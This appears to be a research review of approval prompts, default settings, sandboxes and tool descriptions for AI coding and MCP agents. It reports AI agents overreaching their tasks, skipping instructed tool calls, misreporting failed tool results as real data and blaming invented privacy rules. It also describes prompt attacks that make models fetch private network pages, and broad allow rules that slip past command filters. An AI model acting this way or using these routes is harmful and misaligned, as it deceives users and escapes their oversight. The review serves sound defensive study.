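Servers that ask the user before a destructive action can usually proceed without an answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools, in 19 of the 1,000 repositories, that used elicitation by default. If the host couldn't display the question, 100 of them fell back on a flag that the model could set, 30 proceeded without asking and 38 refused to run. The database tool is therefore typical of the few servers that ask the user.

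### What hosts do by default

Since so few servers ask, the decision usually falls to the host. Yao and colleagues had an AI agent trace an ordinary MCP tool call through the source code of 25 applications and 16 SDKs with default settings. A second agent independently checked 20 of the traces and agreed with all of them. The results differ sharply by type of software.

| Default before an ordinary MCP tool call | Command-line and editor tools | Other applications | SDKs |
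|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompts unless the tool's labels mark it as safe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets an AI classifier decide | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 3 | 13 | 16 |

The command-line and editor tools are mostly coding agents, such as Gemini CLI and VS Code. They can damage files on a developer's own computer, which may be why most of them prompt. Of the 14 other applications, which include chat programs and workflow builders, only the chat program Jan prompts by default. Yet a chat program connected to a company's database can do as much damage as a coding agent.

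*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study limited to coding agents, also found that they usually control MCP tools by default. The study checked 40 agents for ten security mechanisms and confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had one. In 109 of those cases, users had to switch the mechanism on themselves. But controls on MCP tools, which include lists of permitted tools as well as prompts, were active by default in 22 of the 29 agents confirmed to have them.

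The figure of 109 makes the defaults look slightly worse than they are. One of the ten "mechanisms" is a mode that skips approval prompts, so leaving it off is the safe choice. Excluding that mode, users had to switch on 83 of 175 mechanisms, or 47%. Another of the ten is a read-only mode, which was off by default in 30 of 31 agents. A coding agent can't edit code in read-only mode, so nearly everyone would have to switch it off if it were the default.

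#### An approval step that exists and one that applies

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, covered far more software in less detail. They used a language model to classify 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers, and checked samples of the results by hand.

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Records at least some MCP activity in a log | 90.8% |
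| Lets users enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Has a step that stops a tool call until the user approves it | 37.2% |

Only an approval step gives a person a chance to stop a particular action. A log may help someone work out afterwards what went wrong. Disabling a dangerous tool prevents its use, but once a user has enabled a database server, the model can repeatedly delete records through it. One in five applications had neither an approval step nor a way to disable tools.

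The MCP specification permits chat programs to run tools with or without asking the user. NextChat, a popular chat program, runs any tool the model requests after writing a line to its log. ChatMCP opens a dialog box and waits for the user to allow or cancel the call.

Majeed and colleagues counted any application whose code contained an approval step, while Yao and colleagues counted only steps that apply by default. Majeed and colleagues cite the desktop application 5ire as a program that asks for approval before each tool call, but Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step. The teams may have read different versions, or 5ire may have an approval step that doesn't apply by default.

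A looser definition gives a much higher figure. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found approval or authorization controls in 137 of 148 agent projects that could run commands (93%). Their category includes other kinds of authorization, such as requiring a password-like token to reach part of a program. They also recorded whether a control was visible somewhere in the project without testing whether it covered every route to a dangerous action. They found that coverage was often uneven. A project might ask for approval before running a command the model typed directly, but not when a plugin runs the same command.

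### Which change would protect the most users

Whether a person gets to approve a deletion depends on both the server and the host application, so Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the tool would run with no enforced approval. They also calculated the effects of three changes.

| Change | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server blocks | Harmless tools that cause a prompt |
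|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host displays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool's label marks it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user answers its question | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

(The table gives shares of tool and application pairs. The last column covers only harmless tools that the automated search had flagged as possibly destructive.)

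Getting every host to display approval questions would achieve little, because hardly any servers send them. Getting every server to refuse unapproved actions would prevent them all, but most destructive tools would stop working because most hosts can't display the question. Some users would approve an action in the host, and the server would still block it. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains approval from a person, so that servers would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

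Hosts would do the most good without breaking anything if they prompted the user before running any tool not labelled as safe. MCP servers can already use labels called tool annotations to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Under the specification, a tool with no annotations counts as destructive, but almost no hosts act on this. In 39 of the 41 applications and SDKs, labelling an ordinary tool as destructive did not change whether the user saw a prompt.

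The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose labels wrongly mark them as safe. Yao and colleagues assumed that server authors were honest, so these wrong labels would be mistakes. A malicious author could mislabel a tool deliberately, which is why the specification tells hosts not to rely on annotations from servers they don't trust.

The drawback is that hosts would show more prompts for harmless actions. Among harmless tools that the automated search had flagged as dangerous, the share causing a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Hosts would also have to prompt for ordinary searches and file reads whenever the server's author had left out the labels. Whether people would still read the prompts is a separate question.

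The number of extra prompts this would cause depends on how many tools have annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the registry and tried to start each one. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. In a smaller, hand-picked sample of well-known servers, the figure was 41.5%, so studies of popular servers probably make annotations look more common than they are. The random sample left out servers that needed a password or access key, which may include many that act on private accounts.

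In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had annotations on all of their tools, 122 had none, and no server had them on only some. If server authors decided separately for each tool, we would expect many mixed cases. The pattern fits a single decision, or a single oversight, for the whole server. A template or software kit that prompted for annotations whenever an author created a tool might help more than a reminder to annotate the riskiest tools.

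The 60.7% figure counts every application equally, however many people use it. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share fell to 47.5%. That drop is about what we would expect if those seven almost never let a destructive tool run without approval, although the researchers had to rely on the companies' documentation. People who mostly use those products are less exposed than the open-source figures suggest.

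### Bypass or unsafe default

None of the 16 SDKs has an approval step by default. Seven have a dedicated approval setting that is off by default, and a developer who leaves it off bypasses an available safeguard, whether or not she knows about it. Another five let the developer run her own code before each tool call, so she can build an approval step herself. The remaining four offer neither option, so developers who use them have no safeguard to bypass.

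In all 16, the SDK's default is unsafe for destructive tools, much as Java's default of ECB mode is unsafe for encryption. As with ECB, we can't tell from source code counts how many developers made a choice.

OpenAI's SDK shows what switching the setting on involves. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks each tool that needs approval. When the model calls one of those tools, the SDK pauses and returns a list of pending calls. The developer's program has to approve or reject each call and then resume the run. The example in the guide works roughly like this:

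```js
const cancelOrder = tool({
  name: "cancel_order",
  needsApproval: true,
  // inputs and code go here
});

for (const pending of result.interruptions) {
  state.approve(pending);   // approves without asking anyone
}
```

The loop shows how to resume a paused run, and a careful developer would replace its contents with a question to the user. If a developer pastes it unchanged, the program will pause before every cancellation and then approve it automatically. A code scan would find `needsApproval: true` and might count the tool as protected. This is a realistic risk because some Android developers pasted sample settings unedited, though nobody has counted how often it happens with agents.

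Other examples from OpenAI switch approval off. OpenAI's guide to connecting remote MCP servers sets `require_approval` to `"never"` for a server that only searches public documentation, and advises developers to use approvals when they share sensitive data. Its guide to building a server also skips approval for read-only tools, and recommends keeping it for tools that can modify data. Skipping approval is sensible for the tools in these examples, but it becomes dangerous if a developer later changes the server's address and leaves the setting as it was.

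OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, prompts the user for approval before MCP calls unless a tool's labels mark it as safe. But OpenAI lets developers who use its SDK decide whether to require approval. The company warns them in its guide that their applications don't inherit Codex's automatic review of actions and that they must add their own.

SDK designers have a better reason than designers of finished applications to leave approval off by default, because they don't know whether a developer is building a chat window, a phone app or a program that runs unattended overnight. If approval were on by default, each tool call would stop until the developer had written code to answer the approval request. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused every test deletion because nobody could approve it, which was safe but left the requested task undone.

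That reason doesn't apply to the 13 chat and workflow applications with no approval step, at least when someone is using them interactively, because their makers control the interface and could show a prompt. Their users haven't bypassed an approval step, since the software never offered one.

The earlier experiments suggest that few SDK users will turn on approval unprompted, because developers often left out opt-in protection when nothing visible depended on it. An agent without an approval step still works in a demonstration, and usually runs faster. Developers also have more pressing problems. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the difficulties raised in 8,710 discussions of agent projects into four groups: task logic, tools, performance and software versions. None of the four is mainly about human oversight,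 though developers who had never thought about approval would not have raised it.

The effect of turning approval on by default in an SDK is harder to predict. Developers of unattended agents might turn it off again, as many Android developers did with the ban on unencrypted connections, while developers of chat applications could keep it on by adding a dialog box. Researchers can't yet test this by comparing SDKs, because none of the 16 had approval on by default.

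## How people use permission prompts in coding agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But in a trial where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of testers refused it. Many users have also switched prompts off for whole classes of commands. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most prompts with an automatic check by default.

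### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code originally prompted users for permission by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. The prompt shows the command with a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop prompts for similar commands, or refuse it.

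Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude Code describes the work it intends to do. Anthropic concludes that many users approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate is poor evidence for this. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only those five approves 99.5% of them, close to the 100% of a user who approves everything without looking. Real users refused about 30 in every 1,000, which could easily be more than the number of dangerous requests. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean either that users pay less attention or that newer models make fewer bad requests.

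Users also have different reasons for rejecting plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they interrupted an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky command. A developer can judge from a plan whether the agent has understood the task. Rejecting plans shows that she reads them, but not that she would spot a dangerous command.

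### Rules that allow almost anything

Users' settings are better evidence of bypass. An allow rule is a stored setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands by hand, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules look like this:

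```json
{"permissions": {"allow": ["Bash(python:*)"]}}
```

Claude Code will now run any command that begins with `python`, including both of these:

```bash
python run_tests.py
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/ana/photos')"
```

Permission to run any Python command lets a coding agent run a project's tests, but it also lets the agent delete a folder of photographs. Python is a general-purpose programming language, so an agent with this permission can do nearly anything the user could do.

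A second rule forbidding `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, wouldn't help, because the Python command doesn't use `rm`. The agent can also write a script and run it with `python cleanup.py`, which looks harmless. A rule against reading a file of passwords doesn't stop a Python script from opening it. Anthropic's documentation warns that rules about command text are not a security boundary.

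About 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% have a rule allowing a language such as Python or Node. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a handwritten rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule permitted almost anything, and in the second, about half did.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off altogether, according to another 2026 figure. More broadly, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is weaker evidence of risky behaviour, because someone who stops prompts for one familiar test command may have made a sensible choice.

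The economic explanation fits these rules well. A developer may run Python dozens of times in an afternoon, and one line in a settings file saves her those interruptions. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But the rule also covers later commands she has never considered, just as a comment that silences a linter for a whole file also applies to code added later.

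### One dangerous command in a session

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

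Anthropic also ran its automatic check on the same commands. Its published totals give this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%) and the check blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

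Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated prompts wear down attention, although the people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them faster from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

They also had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so their own share of any loss in Herley's inequality was close to zero. The password experiments suggest that an artificial setting may not matter much, since freelancers behaved much the same whether or not they believed the job was real. But those freelancers were protecting other people's passwords, while a Claude Code user may be about to lose her own work. The trial therefore probably overstates how often users would approve such a command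 on their own computers. It is still strong evidence that a competent person can be shown a prompt and not read it.

The 89% figure may be too favorable for a different reason. Anthropic built the check and describes the commands as clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often harder to judge. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

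### What independent studies found

Two surveys suggest that inattention is also common outside Anthropic's data. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, so developers may check the agent's code carefully and still pay little attention to the commands it runs.

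Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Hearing about problems isn't necessarily the cause, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

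Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem to ration their attention, which is reasonable if they can tell from the prompt which requests are risky.

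Both surveys rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be sensible. They didn't ask about allow rules, so a developer whose rules let Python run without prompts could still truthfully report that she reads every prompt.

Two experiments gave people requests that they should have refused, and their participants did much better than Anthropic's testers.

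| Experiment | What participants saw | Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | Shell commands | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of each action | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The user's instructions, the action's history and its consequences | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan | A plain-language description of each action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

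*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompt designs, with 20 volunteers using each. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a conventional prompt gives no reason to refuse. The most detailed design quoted the user's original restriction and explained that the file contained rows from the invoices.

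Participants took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the fullest prompt, compared with 16 seconds with the conventional one, and approved slightly fewer harmless requests (86% instead of 92%). With a plain chronological log of the same facts, they refused 68% of bad requests, and the difference from the fullest design could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving people more context than for any one way of arranging it.

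*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who approved or refused each action individually stopped 60% of the overreach.

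The table cannot rank the prompt designs across experiments because the tasks differ too much. One likely reason for the gap is that between a third and a half of the requests in the two independent experiments were bad. People who keep finding bad requests have reason to keep checking, whereas a Claude Code user may approve hundreds of commands without seeing a bad one. Plain language may also have helped people judge the requests, since a lounge pass is easier to assess than a shell command.

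Yan also tested rules set in advance. Another group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then stopped only 40% of the overreach. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. These participants decided too little in advance, the opposite mistake from that of the developers who allow all Python commands.

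### An automatic check as the default

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an optional auto mode that lets Claude Code read files and edit the project without asking for permission, while a separate AI model reviews riskier actions such as most shell commands. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

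Auto mode also ignores broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, so those commands go through the check. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. For most users, that means far fewer interruptions than a prompt for every command.

On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code on every plan.

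Users who had already set a different starting mode kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. The new default therefore mainly affects people who had left the prompts on. People who had turned off every safeguard would benefit most from the check, but the new default doesn't apply to them unless they accept the offer.

To support the change, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

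Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Developers working on live databases might have kept manual approval because the stakes were high, and their agents would also have had more chances to do serious harm. Counting only flagged sessions could also make auto mode look safer even if it prevented no harm. Suppose each mode had six seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, but the safety systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto-mode ones. The seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode.

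If auto mode does reduce harm, the check may not be the only reason. In manual mode, a broad allow rule can let a harmful command run without a prompt. Auto mode sets those rules aside, which could prevent some harm even without the check.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that can work for hours without stopping is a more attractive product. But it has published some unflattering evidence, including the 17% miss rate and a warning that people who carefully review every action might be worse off in auto mode. The tester trial remains the best evidence for the change, though an independent trial with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing.

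### Sandboxes and other vendors' designs

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, no matter who approves its commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one the company added to Claude Code in October 2025. Shell commands in this sandbox can read files and change those in the project folder, but the operating system prevents them from changing files elsewhere and, by default, from using the network. The Python command that deletes Ana's photographs would fail even if she had allowed all Python commands.

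Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a user who would have seen 50 prompts would see eight. This saves users a lot of effort, but it doesn't show that they read the remaining prompts more carefully.

A sandbox removes an agent's ability to do something, while an allow rule only checks the text of a command. But Claude Code's sandbox restricts only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in file tools and MCP servers run outside it, so an MCP tool that deletes a database would still work. A sandboxed shell command can also delete unsaved work in the project folder, because the agent needs to change files there.

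Sandboxes also take effort to maintain. A developer whose program has to download packages or contact a test server must make exceptions, and each one opens another way out of the sandbox. Someone who finds this tedious may turn the sandbox off, just as PHP developers removed automatic escaping that got in their way.

OpenAI's Codex has one setting for what the agent can touch and another for when it must ask for permission, according to teaching slides from UT Austin. A developer can let the agent work freely within a folder without giving it access to everything outside.

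OpenCode, an open-source agent, has no operating-system sandbox and allows most actions inside the project by default. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), it prompts the user before using folders outside the project or reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords. If a user chooses "always allow" for `git commit`, OpenCode stores a rule that covers only `git commit`, not every Git command. This makes the narrow rule as easy to create as a broad one would be, though users can still write broad rules themselves.

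Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's coding agent can upload changes to its own branch but not directly to the project's main branch. Developers can then review the finished work before merging it, instead of approving each step. This works for code, which is easy to undo before it is merged, but not for sending an email or deleting a database.

### Saving people for the decisions that need them

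The strongest reason to keep some human review is that users know what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the automatic check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user may tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the version history on the server. A model can only guess whether the request covered that, but the user can answer in a few seconds.

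Reviewing permission prompts takes little time if they are rare. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time for the most detailed prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, and two would take about a minute. Few developers would give up 55 minutes a day, but a minute is worth spending to avoid losing a customer database.

But fewer prompts won't necessarily make people more careful. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants stopped 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, no better than the 60% stopped by people who reviewed everything. Ten prompts in a short session are still fairly frequent, though, and wrongly approving a lounge pass does little harm. Neither this experiment nor Anthropic's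 trial tested a prompt that appears once a month and concerns something the user would hate to lose.

The prompt should also give the user something concrete to check. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how. For a database deletion, the prompt might show the database's name, the number of customer records in it and the date of the last backup. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Those developers may just be more careful, but a preview of what a command would destroy could plausibly help others too.

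Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic. Watching and interrupting can work well when the agent misunderstands a programming task, because the developer can stop it and correct the code. But it is a weaker substitute for permission prompts because it can't prevent a deletion that finishes before the developer notices.

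Claude Code users can require a prompt for particular commands, even in auto mode:

```json
{"permissions": {"ask": ["Bash(terraform destroy *)"]}}
```

Terraform manages cloud systems, and this command deletes them. Like other rules about command text, the rule could be bypassed, for example by a Python script that runs Terraform. A team that can't risk such a mistake should keep the production password away from the agent, so that a person has to carry out the deletion. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

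## How models respond to the design of tools

The wording of a tool's description can strongly affect how a model uses it. In one experiment, warnings in the descriptions of vulnerable tools cut the share of successful attacks from 57% to 7%. When models write code, they usually choose well-known safe functions such as parameterized queries, even if nobody mentions security. But they often leave out protection that the task doesn't call for, and they copy insecure patterns from nearby code.

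Only some findings about developers should carry over to models. Extra work and repeated prompts wear developers down, but a model doesn't get bored and loses nothing if a database is deleted. Findings about documentation should carry over, because a model usually sees only a tool's name, description and inputs, not its code. The developers in Acar and colleagues' experiment pasted whatever examples they found, good or bad, and models have learned from many such examples. Limits built into an interface should carry over best, since a query function that rejects joined strings does so whether a developer or a model wrote them.

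### Warnings in a tool's description

Markdownify, an MCP server that converts documents to a simple text format, has a tool called `webpage-to-markdown` that used to fetch any address it received. An attacker could word a request so that the model used the tool to fetch a private page on the server's own network. The tool's description, "Convert a webpage to markdown", gave the model no reason to refuse.

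In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better descriptions could stop such attacks without changing the tools' code. They wrote 792 attack prompts based on 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers and tried them on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their new descriptions listed the sensitive things a tool could do, the inputs an attacker might control, the likely type of vulnerability and the kinds of request to refuse. In a separate comparison, they had the model reconsider each call before making it.

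| Tool description | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded when the model reconsidered each call |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General warning about this family of vulnerabilities | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Warning about the likely vulnerability | 6.7% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong vulnerability worked almost as well as a warning about the right one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model more suspicious of the request, so a server's author may not need to identify the exact flaw. Having the model reconsider each call helped even more, but it adds a step each time.

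Both of the study's measures count successful attacks, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. An author who adds such warnings should therefore check that ordinary requests still work. Attackers can also keep trying. With the best description and no second look, about 9% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An attacker with ten different prompts of similar quality would have about a 61% chance of succeeding with at least one, assuming their chances were independent.

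A tool's description is only a request to the model, the weakest of the assurance levels, so it can't replace a fix to the code. But such fixes can be difficult or incomplete. Shi and colleagues examined 41 fixes, which changed an average of 204 lines, and found that four left the tool exploitable. Markdownify's developers added a check that rejected private addresses, but a commenter pointed out that attackers could still get around it. Running the tool on a machine with no route to the private network would prevent it from reaching those addresses, even if a prompt tricked the model or the check had a gap. Only two of the 41 fixes isolated the tool in this way, and three removed the vulnerable feature.

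Warnings are still a sensible stopgap because they take minutes to write, while the fixes took an average of 37 days. But of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers, only 7% had any security guidance in their descriptions.

### Which tool the model picks

Descriptions also affect which tool a model chooses. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code in 10,831 MCP servers collected by March 2025. They found repeated tool names in 73% of the servers, wrong explanations of an input in 3,449 and no description of the returned result in 3,093. Another 773 left out side effects. This last flaw is less common but potentially the most dangerous. If saving a report also overwrites the previous one, for example, a model without access to the code can get that information only from the description.

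The researchers then rewrote the tools' descriptions without changing the code, and gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 requests across ten types of server. The model chose a tool 17.8% of the time when the description clearly explained what the tool did and when to use it, and 6.2% when it didn't. Accuracy also mattered (15.9% against 7.1%), while removing clutter made little difference (10.6% against 9.1%).

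In a second experiment, the model had to choose from groups of five real servers that did the same job. Wang and colleagues improved the description of one server in each group, and the model chose that server 72% of the time. They compared this with the 20% expected from a random choice, not with the same server's share before the rewrite, so the gain from rewriting is uncertain.

Neither experiment measured whether the resulting calls were correct or safe. A well-described server with dangerous code would presumably have the same advantage. If an agent has both a narrow, safe tool and a general, risky one, a vague description of the narrow tool may lead the model to choose the risky one. A better description makes the safe choice more likely, but the model can still choose the general tool unless developers remove it.

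Agents may not use a tool even when directly instructed to. *CodeCompass* (2026) gave coding agents a tool that describes how the parts of a project fit together and told them to call it before editing any file. In 51 of 88 trials (58%), the agent never called it. That included all 30 trials on tasks that depended on the project's structure, which the tool was mainly meant to help with. A differently formatted prompt increased its use on some tasks but not on those. An agent can edit a file without the tool, just as a login page works with plain-text passwords. If a check has to happen before a deletion, the surrounding program should therefore run it instead of relying on the model to call it.

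### Commands, examples and schemas

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and tested it on 300 real programming problems. The agent solved 18.0% of them, compared with 11.0% when it had only an ordinary command line.

One command showed search results one at a time, much as a text editor does for a person. With this command the agent solved 12.0% of the problems, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no search command, because it tended to step through every result until it ran out of budget. A short list of all the matching files worked better. This is a good reason not to assume that an interface that suits people will suit a model. The editing command rejected any change that introduced a syntax error and showed the agent what was wrong. Without that check, the agent solved 15.0%, which is three percentage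 points lower, but the difference is only nine problems and could be due to chance.

Current advice from AI companies emphasizes descriptions more. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". It recommends at least three or four sentences on what a tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each input means and what the tool doesn't return. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends building a prototype and testing it with agents. The SWE-agent researchers discovered the problem with their search command this way.

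Anthropic also suggests combining related operations, such as creating, reviewing and merging a proposed code change, into one tool with an input that selects the action. This gives the model fewer tools to choose between, but it can make permissions less precise. If reviewing and merging are separate tools, a user can allow reviews and still get a prompt before a merge, whereas an allow rule for a combined tool covers both unless the host also inspects the input. Actions that can do serious damage are probably better kept in separate tools.

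Examples can help a model fill in complicated inputs. *Advanced tool use*, an Anthropic article, reports that adding sample calls raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90% in internal tests. It recommends leaving validation to the schema, a machine-readable definition of the inputs that a tool accepts. A schema for a refund tool might include this:

```json
{"order_id": {"type": "string"},
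 "amount":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50}}
```

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested whether schemas improve tool use by giving a model the same rules as prose or as a schema. With the schema, the model made fewer malformed calls but just as many valid calls that were wrong for the task. It solved no tasks in either condition, probably because it had only half a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The distinction between malformed and wrong calls still holds, because a $40 refund on the wrong customer's order would follow the schema above.

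A schema can work as documentation and as a limit. When the model reads it, it is another form of wording, and that is the effect Sigdel and Baral measured. When the program enforces it, the model can't refund $4,000 in one call, however badly it has misunderstood the request. (It could still make 80 refunds of $50, so the program would also need a limit on the total.)

### Empty results and error messages

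Suppose an agent checks for unpaid orders before closing a customer's account. The order database times out, and the tool returns an empty list. The agent concludes that there are no unpaid orders and closes the account.

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested how models respond when a tool fails but reports success. Singh gave routine office requests and 12 tools to four models from 2024, then replaced each tool's result with an empty list, an empty field, an unfamiliar error code or a record with most of its contents missing. Every result carried the status code 200, which normally means that a request succeeded. In 56.6% of 396 valid responses, the model treated the result as real data, for example by reporting that it had found no transactions. In most of the others, it reported a technical failure.

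The 56.6% score for the empty lists is harsh, because a working tool also returns an empty list with a success code when there are no records. The model could not tell a failure from an absence of records, and the tool's author is at least as much to blame. Misreading an error code as an absence of records is a clearer mistake by the model, and the two OpenAI models made it often.

A tool can make the two cases easy to distinguish:

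```json
{"ok": true,  "orders": []}
{"ok": false, "error": "Order database timed out. Unpaid orders unknown. Retry once, then stop."}
```

The second message includes what to do next because some models didn't stop after an error. Singh excluded 66 runs that reached their step limit, and the two Llama models in particular tended to keep retrying when they got the unfamiliar error code. Clear errors should also make models less likely to invent explanations. When Singh added a general instruction to protect privacy, responses that blamed a nonexistent privacy or security rule rose from 1 of 396 to 15 of 380.

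Better error messages still rely on the model to read them correctly. The program can protect the customer even if the model misreads them, by blocking account closure until the order check has succeeded.

### The code that models write

Models now seem to write safer database queries than the examples developers used to copy. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) gave nine freely downloadable models 31 programming tasks and compared their code with Stack Overflow answers. The models used a parameterized query in 88% of their 52 database samples, compared with half of the 16 Stack Overflow answers. Two of those answers joined a visitor's text into the query, but none of the models' samples did.

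The models were less careful with shell commands. Five of 12 samples ran one in a risky way, compared with one of seven forum answers, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference. The models also often wrote a placeholder password or key directly into the program, where a developer might forget to replace it. Rashidi concludes that models do well when the safe choice is a well-known library function and worse when they have to anticipate a threat not mentioned in the prompt.

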